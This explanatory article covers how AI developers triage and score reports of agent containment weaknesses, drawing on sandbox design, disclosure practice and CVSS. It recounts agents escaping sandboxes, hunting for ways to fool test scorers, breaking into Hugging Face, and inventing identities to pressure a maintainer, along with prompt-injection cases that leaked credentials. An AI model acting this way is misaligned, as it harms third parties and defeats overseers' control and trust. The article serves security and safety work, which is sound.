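# How AI developers should classify and triage reports of agent containment weaknesses

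## What is a containment weakness, and what happens to a report of one?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running code, editing files or sending network requests. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for example, edit a program's files and run its tests themselves, rather than only suggesting changes for a person to apply. Because an agent can do damage with this access, developers set technical limits on what it can reach, whatever it tries to do. These limits are called containment. A containment weakness is a flaw that lets an agent, or code it runs, reach something the developer meant these limits to block.

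Independent security researchers often find such flaws, and they usually report them to the developer in private. The developer must then triage the report, which means deciding whether it is valid and in scope, how severe the flaw is, and how soon to fix it. Security teams developed their triage habits and tools for ordinary software, where the attacker is typically a person trying to gain unauthorized access.

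### The limits around an agent

Agents need containment partly because outsiders can steer them through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six government agencies from five countries wrote together, gives the example of a phishing email whose instructions get the agent monitoring the inbox to download malware. Agents also break containment with no outsider involved. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

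Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into the chance that something fails and the damage that would follow. Engineers call the second part the blast radius, meaning everything an agent could damage or leak if a given limit failed. Better training lowers the chance of failure, while containment caps the blast radius.

The lightest form of containment is a process sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces around a running program. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a user's own computer runs the agent's commands by default in a sandbox where they can write only to the current project folder and cannot use the network. A virtual machine is a heavier form of containment, a simulated computer with its own operating system that runs inside the real one. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs its code in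 a virtual machine. On the user's computer, that code can access only the folder the user selected and a folder of Claude's own settings.

File permissions govern what the agent may do with the files it can see. Cowork can open a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion, and a user who wants some contracts summarized needs only the read-only setting. A network allowlist contains the only destinations that sandboxed code may contact. A coding agent might need only the public registry that supplies its software packages and the company's own code server. OpenAI uses a similar network policy when it runs Codex internally, allowing expected destinations, blocking others, and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones.

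An approval prompt stops the agent before an action and waits for a person to approve it, such as when Codex tries to edit a file outside the project folder. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts and paid less attention to each one as the prompts piled up. Adding an operating-system sandbox to Claude Code cut prompts by 84%, because commands inside the sandbox could mostly run without approval.

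These limits overlap but cover different things, so a triage team has to know which limit should have stopped an action before it can call the action an escape. According to Anthropic's guide to isolating Claude Code, the built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, while a container or virtual machine can enclose the whole program, including its file tools and add-ons. A report that Claude Code's file tool can open a folder closed to sandboxed commands would therefore describe documented behavior.

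A containment weakness can exist even when the limit works exactly as its engineers built it. An outside party reported to Anthropic that an attacker could use Cowork to move a user's files into the attacker's own Anthropic account through a destination on the allowlist. The filter had checked the destination correctly, but this was still a containment weakness because the filter allowed a transfer that Anthropic had wanted to prevent. Anthropic counted the filter as the component that failed and rebuilt it to check whose account the traffic belonged to.

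### Flaws in behavior and flaws in limits

In one example of a behavior risk from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, an operator tells an agent to maximize a server's uptime, and the agent switches off security updates to avoid restarts. The agent's containment did not fail, because the agent had permission to change that setting and used it badly. The agencies treat excessive privileges and faulty configuration as separate risks, and their examples of faulty configuration include an incomplete or outdated allowlist that gives an agent access beyond its intended privilege.

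Flaws in a model's behavior and flaws in its sandbox need different repairs. Anthropic says that training, system prompts and classifiers shape only what an agent tends to do. On one benchmark of prompt injection, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Someone who talks a model into misbehaving has therefore found one instance of a failure that occurs at some rate, which the developer can lower but not bring to zero. A hole in a sandbox is usually a defect in conventional code, which an engineer can find and fix.

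A single incident can involve both bad model behavior and a containment weakness. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, in a controlled exercise, tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that looked like routine work. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Because the instruction came from the legitimate user, the defenses built into the model had no anomaly to detect. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have prevented the leak, with network controls to block the transfer and file boundaries to keep the credentials out of Claude's reach.

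Developers often handle reports of software flaws separately from reports of problems with a model's responses. Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 covers flaws in infrastructure and code, and directs jailbreaks and other problems with a model's responses to a separate email address. NVIDIA has argued for a similar division in the public catalog of software flaws, because it says the real vulnerabilities are usually in the frameworks and applications around a model rather than in the model itself. A containment weakness counts as a software flaw under this division, but its consequences depend on what the model does, which makes it harder to handle through the ordinary process.

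### The life of an ordinary report

*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, describes five roles. A finder discovers the flaw, and a reporter, often the same person, sends it in. The vendor (here, the developer) checks and repairs it. A coordinator sometimes helps when several parties must act together, and the deployer installs the fix. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, the working handbook of a company that makes tools for software teams, describes the same sequence as day-to-day steps.

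**Intake.** The finder files the report to GitLab through HackerOne, a company that hosts bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reports within a published scope. HackerOne's triage staff read the report first and, if they can confirm it, pass it to the GitLab security engineer on rotation. Anthropic, which also uses HackerOne, promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and pays only the first person to report a given flaw.

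GitLab's engineer may find that the report is out of scope, duplicates an earlier one, asks for a new feature, or is accurate but needs no action. In any of these cases, the finder normally gets no reward. GitLab sometimes still opens a work item for an out-of-scope report that points to something worth fixing, so users may benefit.

**Reproduction.** Someone working for the developer must then reproduce the flaw. GitLab usually trusts HackerOne's confirmation but repeats the test when the severity or full impact is unclear. Its engineers then write their own test, in case the finder's version hides something malicious. Anthropic pays nothing for a report with too little detail to reproduce the flaw.

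**Severity.** The engineer scores the flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates technical severity from 0 to 10, and a colleague checks the result. The score determines the size of the bounty and helps set the deadline for the fix, so a low score costs the finder money and leaves users exposed for longer. When one report chains several new flaws together, GitLab scores each flaw separately for the public record and the whole chain for the bounty.

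**Reward and fix.** GitLab pays part of the bounty at triage for reports of medium severity and above. Once 30 days have passed, it may pay an approved award before anyone has confirmed the fix. The product and engineering managers for the affected feature take over the fix, and the security team writes to the finder at least once a month. The finder may get to test the fix before the report closes.

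A CVE is a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), authorized organizations assign these identifiers within an agreed scope. The organization whose scope fits best, often the product's supplier, gets the first chance to assign one. It must give the identifier to the person who reported the flaw and publish the record within 72 hours of disclosing it. Developers usually also publish an advisory, which describes the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. Companies that run the software rely on advisories to learn that they need to update. Until the advisory is out, the finder normally stays silent under coordinated disclosure, an agreement to report privately and publish after a fix or a deadline. GitLab makes its own file on a flaw public 90 days after the patch.

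The way a report closes also follows the finder around, because HackerOne keeps a reputation score for each one. HackerOne's *Report States* lists the outcomes:

| Outcome | What it means | Change in reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The developer has fixed the flaw | +7 |
| Informative | The information is valid but requires no action; often used for out-of-scope reports and accepted risks | 0 |
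| Duplicate | Someone reported the flaw earlier, or the developer already knew of it | +2, 0 or −5, depending on how the original report closed |
| Not Applicable | The report shows no reproducible issue and no security effect | −5 |
| Spam | The report describes no legitimate vulnerability | −10 |

Developers sometimes reverse a dismissal. If a later report makes GitLab realize that it wrongly dismissed an earlier one, it reopens the original and pays the second finder for exposing the mistake. Getting a CVE for an unpublished flaw is harder when the supplier decides that no vulnerability exists, because the CVE Program's rules then require the request to go through dispute resolution. The first judgment therefore matters a lot, and teams are making it under growing pressure. Participants at a CVE Program (2026) forum in July said that AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities have increased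 the number of reports and added work at every stage from triage to CVE assignment.

### A hypothetical report

The allowlist report is an invented example. A developer sells a coding agent that runs its code in a sandbox. Users can list hosts on the settings page, where the developer promises that sandboxed code can contact only those hosts. One customer lists two hosts, a package registry and the company's code server. A finder shows that code inside the sandbox can contact any host on the internet, and the developer's engineers reproduce the result.

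The person at the keyboard could already contact any host by opening a browser, so the flaw gives them no new access. It matters only if the agent or the text it reads is hostile. Security people would call this the agent as adversary, meaning that the agent itself takes the forbidden action, whether or not an outsider prompted it.

The setup is close to that of a real product, Claude Code. In its sandbox documentation, Anthropic describes a network boundary for the commands Claude runs that "holds regardless of what the model chose to run". Commands the developer types into Claude Code usually run outside that boundary, with the developer's full access. Anthropic also cautions on the same page that the sandbox is not a complete isolation boundary.

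The triage team can easily take in and reproduce this report, but its scope and severity are harder to judge. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability partly as conditions that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy", and a list of permitted hosts is clearly an explicit policy. Under the same rules, however, a condition with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, and one example of impact is an increase in an attacker's access. Here the user gains no access, but access from inside the sandbox has grown from two hosts to all hosts.

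A team that judges the allowlist report from the user's position could close it as Informative, with no bounty, no CVE and perhaps no fix. It might also call the report a defense-in-depth finding, meaning a flaw in a layer the developer treats as extra protection rather than as a security boundary it has promised to maintain and fix. A team that judges from the sandbox's position would conclude that the developer broke a promise it made on the settings page, and that a customer's source code could be sent anywhere. Before it can score the flaw, the team has to decide whose access it is measuring and whether an agent that works for the user can count as the attacker.

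## Who is the attacker when an agent crosses its own limits?

Anthropic sorts the security risks of agents into three kinds by source. User misuse covers people who direct an agent to do harm, either on purpose or by running a command they don't understand. Model misbehavior covers harmful actions that nobody asked the agent to take. External attackers reach the agent through its tools, files or network connections, using either prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software around it.

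In the allowlist report, code inside a coding agent's sandbox could contact any host instead of only the two on the customer's list. A malicious user gains almost nothing from this hole, because they could upload the company's source code from a browser. The hole matters more for careless users, who, like the employee in Anthropic's phishing exercise, need the limit to protect them from their own mistakes.

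An external attacker gains much more from the hole. With the list intact, planted text could make the agent send source code only to the package registry or the company's own server, but the hole lets the agent send it straight to the attacker. Triage teams know such cases well. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a stranger's project run code through Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust it. In each case a team could identify the attacker, the victim and the security boundary between them, and Anthropic fixed all three flaws.

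Model misbehavior is harder to picture as an attack. Suppose a package is missing from the registry, and the agent fetches a copy from an unknown site to finish the job. A triage team won't find an attacker in this report, and the user may even be pleased. Yet the company's rule about where its software comes from has failed, and the copy could be malicious. Anthropic doesn't expect better models to remove this risk because, although they make fewer mistakes, they are also "better at finding unexpected paths to a goal".

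The same fix works in all of these cases. Anthropic similarly points out that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, whoever or whatever is behind the attempt. A team can therefore fix the flaw before deciding which attacker is most likely, but it has to decide before rating the flaw, because severity depends partly on what the attacker must already have.

### The case for a low rating

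A developer has two decent reasons to rate the allowlist report low. One is that the user already holds the privileges. The agent works for the user, so a flaw that gives it more of the user's own access doesn't give one person access to another's data. Broadcom's *VMSA-2026-0006* (2026), a security advisory for VMware's virtual machine software, gives a score of only 2.7 out of 10 to a flaw that lets a malicious administrator perform certain operations without being logged. Presumably the administrator could have performed them anyway. Some bounty rules exclude insiders altogether.

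The other reason is that an attacker must control the agent before the hole is useful, and a single attempt at prompt injection rarely works against a well-defended model. Security teams usually lower a rating when an attack depends on something unlikely happening first. Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues*, the rules of the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, generally lower a flaw's severity by one or more levels when there is a significant mitigating factor. If the attack needs the user to do something no user would realistically do, Chromium generally stops treating the flaw as a security bug. A hole that matters only after someone has gotten the model to use it might seem to deserve a similarly reduced rating. Engineers' time is also limited, and working on a hole like this takes time away from flaws that strangers can exploit today.

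### The agent is already inside

An attacker who uses a hostile web page has to exploit a flaw in the browser before running arbitrary code inside the browser's sandbox. A coding agent meets this hardest precondition from the start, because customers buy it to run code of its own choosing inside its sandbox. The agent then needs only a reason to use a hole in the sandbox, which might come from planted text, a careless prompt, or a task it can't finish any other way.

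Repeated attempts made prompt injection far more successful on the benchmark that Anthropic cites, and an agent with a large budget can also spend days trying one route after another on its own task. A customer who lists two hosts is restricting the agent, regardless of the customer's own privileges.

Still, the reply is much stronger if agents exploit containment weaknesses without an outsider telling them to. If they almost never do, the developer has a fair case for rating such reports somewhat less severe.

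### Agents that crossed limits unprompted

Anthropic says that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and that one model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. This evidence is thin because Anthropic doesn't count the episodes, so it shows that such things happen but not how often.

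In the best-documented case, from July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. It had loosened the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing this, and it gave the agents no direct internet access. They reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also used four accounts on four other services. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test.

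Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was accelerating, over 90% quickly took part.

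Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The instructions told each agent to use one particular flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. Agents looked for a way to fool the automated scorer instead. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues to how the scorer worked, while OpenAI put more weight on the search for solutions. Either way, the agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as out of scope. They also gained nothing by it, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to beat.

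One commentator in Scientific American thought this was less alarming than it sounded: "It's not gone rogue. Its way out of it was to cheat, basically." That may well be a fair description of the model, but it does little to lower the severity of the weaknesses, since Hugging Face lost control of its servers to agents that were only trying to pass a test.

A triage team can learn at least as much from the weeks before the break-in as from the motive. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On July 4, heavy agent activity knocked out the internal service that supplied the agents with software packages. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Its staff removed exposed credentials, blocked a known route to higher privileges and rebuilt the service, but the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board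 or see why it mattered. OpenAI then resumed the tests. According to its timeline, agents regained internet access on July 8, the day the service was rebuilt. Three days later they were running code on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on July 19, the same day that agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this history as a failure to act on several warnings. The team also misclassified the July 5 incident, handling it much like any other outage caused by a security flaw, so it repaired the service without realizing that the agents themselves were the intruders and would come back.

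The label "unprompted" fits slightly less well because the agents relied on each other. On the board, agents received requests and assignments from other agents, and Wijk and colleagues think they may have taken these as instructions. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Because no user asked for this and no outsider planted it, the behavior fits best under model misbehavior, but the way it spread looks a lot like prompt injection from inside the developer's own systems.

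There are good reasons to be cautious about the numbers. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the investigators' report, although the investigators wrote that they had disclosed any redactions important to their conclusions. They could not run the main model themselves. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved, for much of the analysis, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their remit did not include determining whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern. The setting was also extreme, with tens of thousands of agents, weakened safeguards, and hacking tasks that were sometimes impossible. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about "dangerous actions that no human directed", which seems right, but the incident can't be used to estimate how often coding agents would act this way on customers' computers.

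On July 28, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found something similar in a hacking exercise it had set seven models on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

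Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The 19 actions were not independent, because most belonged to one sustained effort by one agent.

Strictly speaking, AISI had no containment weakness to report, because it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and none of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox. The case bears on who the attacker is because the agents chose hostile actions that nobody had requested, though the evidence is mixed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, and AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.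 AISI doesn't yet know when the agents understood that their targets were real. It advises other testers that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

Both large incidents happened during hacking tests, where one would expect agents to look for holes, and the evidence from everyday work is mostly anecdotal. Together, this still seems enough to show that a containment weakness can lead to harm without an outside attacker, but developers have little evidence for judging how much to worry about an office assistant.

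### Fields that assume a hostile occupant

Makers of browsers and virtual machines rate flaws on the assumption that whatever runs inside the limit may already be hostile, without waiting for such evidence.

Chromium runs the code of web pages in sandboxed renderer processes, while a separate browser process outside the sandbox acts with the user's privileges. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* commits the project to protecting users even after an attacker has beaten the security checks inside a renderer. The severity guidelines then assign levels to flaws in the sandbox:

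| Level | What Chromium puts there | Target for the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Chains of bugs "that can lead to code execution outside of the sandbox" | To all users in under 30 days |
| High | Sandbox escapes that "require the precondition of a compromised renderer" | To all users in under 60 days |
| Medium | Bugs "not harmful on their own but potentially harmful when combined with other bugs" | The current stable release or the next one |
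| Low | "A bug that reduces the effectiveness of the sandbox" | Case by case |

Chromium rates a sandbox escape one severity level lower because the attacker still has to compromise the renderer. If the attacker has a second bug that does this, the whole chain is Critical. Escaping an agent's sandbox is closer to the full chain, since hostile instructions can arrive as plain text and the agent can already run code. An escape that gives an agent the user's full privileges should therefore not be rated one level lower. The allowlist hole is less serious than such an escape because it opens only the network, but it removes the network limit completely, so "reduces the effectiveness" would understate it.

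Chromium also calls its approach "defense in depth" but still rates a renderer escape High, so the phrase alone evidently doesn't determine how serious a flaw is.

Other browser ratings account for the precondition differently or not at all. A 2025 flaw in Firefox on Windows let a compromised child process escape the sandbox, and Rapid7, a security company, lists it with the maximum CVSS score of 10. CVSS and Chromium's four levels are different scales, so the comparison is loose. Under Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), the top reward for a Firefox sandbox escape goes only to attacks that compromise the parent process.

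Virtual machines are an even closer match, because anyone who rents or uses one can run whatever they like inside it. Broadcom's *VMSA-2025-0013* (2025) describes the attacker as "a malicious actor with local administrative privileges on a virtual machine". One flaw, which Broadcom scored 9.3 (Critical), lets that attacker run code on the host, the physical computer that runs the virtual machine. Broadcom listed the privileges required as "none" even though the attacker is an administrator, probably because being an administrator inside the virtual machine gives no rights on the host. If privileges are counted this way, the objection that the attacker "already has access" is weak.

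Broadcom does score a flaw lower when another limit still contains the attack. A second flaw in the same advisory scored 9.3 on VMware's desktop products, where the attacker could run code on the user's computer, but 8.4 on its server product, where another sandbox still contained the attack. That difference can change the repair schedule. Under a 2022 response policy, VMware starts work on a Critical flaw immediately but releases the fix for an Important one (7.0 to 8.9) in the next planned maintenance or update release.

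Broadcom's 2026 advisory applies both ways of thinking. It gives 9.3 to a new flaw that lets a hostile virtual machine run code on its host, and 2.7 to the flaw that lets an administrator avoid the logs. The difference makes sense because the administrator already has power over the host, while the virtual machine is supposed to have none. For the allowlist report, a team needs to know whether the agent is more like the administrator or the virtual machine.

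### Where the comparison breaks down

The agent in the allowlist report is like the virtual machine in its network access, because the customer has told it to stay within two hosts. In other ways an agent is more like the administrator. It often has the user's credentials, and its task may require it to read private files, change code and send messages, so it can do serious damage without crossing any limit.

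Anthropic once treated an allowlist entry as a destination that Claude was allowed to contact. After an outsider showed that Cowork could leak files through an approved destination, Anthropic began to treat each entry as a "capability grant", because the agent gains every function available there. Rules written for renderers or virtual machines cover escapes from the sandbox, but in the Cowork case the sandbox worked. Anthropic warns that when a poisoned document steers an agent into leaking data through a tool it is allowed to use, the log shows only "a successful, authorized API call", so the team has to work out what the user wanted before it can tell that anything went wrong.

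Some agents can also leave the sandbox with permission. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can lead it to run a command unsandboxed. Cowork's original virtual machine had no component that could grant such an exception. A command that ran outside Claude Code's sandbox might therefore result from a bug, a bad approval or an exception working as designed, but a command that escaped the original Cowork machine would be much clearer evidence of a flaw.

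Browser makers assume that web pages are hostile partly because anyone can publish one. An AI developer, however, trains and tests its own agent and can make it less likely to misbehave, and AISI reported that the overwhelming majority of its runs went as intended even under permissive conditions. Assuming that an agent is hostile is a way to test whether a limit works, but a team that treats this assumption as a prediction about the next session will overstate the urgency of some reports.

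Much of the disagreement is about whose permissions the agent has. Anthropic hasn't decided whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user and inherit the user's permissions, and it suspects the answer will be a blend. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which gets a narrower, separately revocable token for each session. An agent that exceeds the token's permissions has gained access it was never given, which a security team would recognize as ordinary privilege escalation. If the agent instead inherits all of the user's permissions, the argument that the user "already holds the privileges" is much harder to answer.

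In the allowlist report, the developer's settings page already defines the network limit by giving sandboxed code access to two hosts, regardless of what the user can reach. The team should therefore assume that the attacker is code inside the sandbox that starts with access to those two hosts. It can then rate how much access the weakness adds without first proving whether the agent, a careless user or a stranger would use it.

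## Can CVSS score a containment weakness?

After deciding who the attacker is, a triage team must score the flaw's severity. The usual tool is CVSS, maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US nonprofit. FIRST released version 3.1 in 2019 and version 4.0 in 2023, and new vulnerability records still use both.

### How version 3.1 produces a score

A scorer starts by choosing a value for each of eight base metrics. Seven have numerical weights, while the eighth, Scope, determines which form of the equation applies. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, list the weights:

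| Metric | What the scorer decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62 (0.68 if scope changes), High 0.27 (0.50 if scope changes) |
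| User Interaction (UI) | Whether a person other than the attacker must take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or Changed |
| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I), Availability (A) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

The scorer writes these choices as a short string called a vector, in which AV:L means a local attack and C:H means a high loss of confidentiality. The rest is arithmetic. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, gives the formulas, in which each letter stands for the weight of the chosen value:

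- Combined loss = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
- Impact if scope is unchanged = 6.42 × combined loss
- Impact if scope changes = 7.52 × (combined loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined loss − 0.02)¹⁵
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The base score is impact plus exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if scope changes. The scorer caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to the next tenth, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. If there is no impact, the score is 0. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

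Scope is the CVSS metric closest to containment. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide*, scope changes when a flaw in a component under one security authority affects resources under another. The guide's examples include a process that gets around its sandbox and a virtual machine that can read files on its host. So CVSS can represent containment weaknesses, at least in principle.

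### Three attackers, three scores

The hole described in the allowlist report would mainly expose the customer's source code, so each score here assumes a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity or availability.

If an outsider plants instructions in a code repository that the user must open, the attack is local, needs no privileges and requires user action. Its impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595, and its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.835. Their sum, 5.430, rounds up to a score of 5.5.

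If the attacker is the agent itself, the team can treat it as an insider with low privileges who crosses a boundary without anyone's help. Scope now changes, so the impact is 7.52 × 0.531 − 3.25 × 0.54¹⁵ = 3.993. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 2.012. Multiplying their sum, 6.005, by 1.08 gives 6.485, which rounds up to a score of 6.5.

A remote attacker might not need the user to do anything, for instance if the agent works through incoming bug reports unattended. Impact is still 3.595, but exploitability rises to 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887. The sum is 7.482, which rounds up to a score of 7.5.

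All three vectors have low attack complexity and the same losses, so they differ only in the four choices below.

| Attacker | Attack vector | Privileges required | User interaction | Scope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a malicious repository | Local | None | Required | Unchanged | 5.5 (Medium) |
| The agent as a low-privileged insider | Local | Low | None | Changed | 6.5 (Medium) |
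| Remote attacker who needs no user action | Network | None | None | Unchanged | 7.5 (High) |

The hole and the stolen code are the same in every row, but the rating changes from Medium to High depending on who the scorer assumes the attacker is. FIRST tells scorers to count only the access that an attacker gains, and a malicious user would gain none. The formula returns 0.0 when there is no impact, so a team that accepts the argument that "the user already holds the privileges" would give the weakness no CVSS severity.

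Two careful scorers could still disagree after settling on the agent as the attacker. Each row below changes one metric in the agent's vector:

| Change | Argument for it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Scope unchanged | The sandbox already allows some traffic out | 5.5 (Medium) |
| No privileges required | The agent has no rights outside the sandbox | 7.1 (High) |
| Network attack vector | The leak needs a network connection | 7.7 (High) |

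The argument for unchanged scope comes from another example in FIRST's guide. If an application already gives users restricted access to shared resources and a flaw gives them more, the guide counts no scope change because a valid path across the boundary already existed. That reasoning could apply to two permitted hosts, although the guide also says that bypassing a sandbox changes scope. The argument about privileges follows how Broadcom treats administrators inside a virtual machine.

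Network seems to be the best-supported choice of attack vector. FIRST describes a local attacker who tricks a privileged program into sending sensitive data to a server the attacker chooses, and scores this as Network because the attacker needs a connection to collect the data. The allowlist report is very similar. Scoring it as Network would give the agent the highest severity score of the three attackers and raise the malicious repository's score from 5.5 to 6.5.

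When several base scores apply to one flaw but the scorer publishes only one, FIRST requires it to be the highest. FIRST wrote this rule for flaws that affect several versions or platforms differently, but a developer could reasonably extend it to flaws that score differently for different plausible attackers.

### What version 4.0 changes

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no Scope metric with two sets of impact ratings, one for the vulnerable system and one for "subsequent systems", meaning anything else the attack harms. This suits containment better because a scorer can record that an escape did little to the sandbox but exposed everything on the user's computer.

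The scorer still has to decide where the vulnerable system ends. FIRST says that two systems count as one when one of them serves only the other, as with a smart speaker and its database. A sandbox built solely for an agent would then be part of the agent's system. Source code in the agent's workspace might also belong to that system, while the user's other files would be part of a subsequent system. The specification doesn't cover agents, so this is only one possible reading.

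Version 4.0 also splits the old Attack Complexity metric in two. Attack Complexity now covers defenses an attacker must get around, and a new metric, Attack Requirements, covers other conditions the attack depends on, such as favorable timing. User Interaction has three values: None, Passive (the user does something ordinary) and Active (the user takes a specific, conscious step).

FIRST's working group sorted about 15 million possible CVSS vectors into 270 sets and asked experts to compare them. The group then ranked the sets by severity and compressed the ranking into a scale from 0 to 10. A lookup table gives the top score for each set, and a calculation lowers it for less severe vectors in the same set, so there is no short equation to work through by hand.

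Scorers can add supplemental metrics, which never affect the score. The Automatable metric records whether an attacker can reliably automate the whole attack, from reconnaissance to exploitation, across many targets. A developer might answer yes for the allowlist hole if the same planted text would work on every customer's agent. The Safety metric records whether exploitation could predictably injure someone. A customer who runs the product can also record a safety impact in the environmental metrics, a separate group that does affect the score.

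Another optional metric, Exploit Maturity, can lower the score if nobody has reported attacks or published exploit code. That makes sense for most software, but less for a containment weakness, since a capable agent may be able to work out an exploit on its own.

### Is the number any good?

Some objections to CVSS are not specific to agents. Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argued in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018) that nobody had justified the formula "empirically or theoretically". In *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021), Spring, Hatleback and colleagues criticized the system for ignoring context and consequences for human life, for example when a flaw affects a medical device.

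The formula's history helps explain the complaint about it. In 2014 and 2015, FIRST's working group labeled a set of real flaws by severity and hired mathematicians to find an equation that roughly reproduced the labels. The specification doesn't explain the resulting constants, the fifteenth power, or why ordered categories such as Low and High can be treated as quantities and multiplied.

Mell and colleagues, including Spring, agreed that such arithmetic is invalid in most cases. They argued that it is acceptable if people use the scores only to rank flaws, and then tested the ranking. Twelve experts from FIRST's working group compared 66 vectors, which covered 90% of the flaws in the National Vulnerability Database. The researchers combined the comparisons and looked for the set of scores closest to CVSS's that was fully consistent with them. CVSS differed from that set by 0.13 points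 on average and 0.40 at most, and it put only one of the 66 vectors in the wrong severity band.

Mell and colleagues showed that the CVSS formula reflects what its maintainers think. They didn't test whether the maintainers are right about harm, and they left more than 2,400 less common vectors unexamined. Their experts also received vectors with the metric values already chosen, whereas most of the disagreement over the allowlist report comes from choosing those values.

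Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues studied that earlier step in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023). They gave 196 CVSS users written descriptions of four flaws each. For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70% chose a network attack vector and 30% a local one. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, about 60% chose local and 40% network. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, agreement was 0.33 for the Chrome flaw and 0.21 for the Acrobat flaw, which the researchers classed as poor.

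Participants also disagreed about User Interaction and Scope, which are among the choices that separate the three scores for the allowlist report. Nine months later, 59 participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% changed a severity rating. Participants' experience and knowledge of the documentation mattered less than the metrics themselves.

The researchers deliberately chose metrics and types of flaw that experienced scorers found contentious, so scorers may agree more on other flaws, but containment weaknesses tend to raise the same contentious points. The study also included two missing safeguards that can make an attack easier but cause no damage by themselves. CVSS should rate the severity of such flaws as None, but participants scored them inconsistently too, which suggests that scores may also vary for findings that a developer considers defense in depth. Although 85% of participants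 thought CVSS was inconsistent, 80% found it useful.

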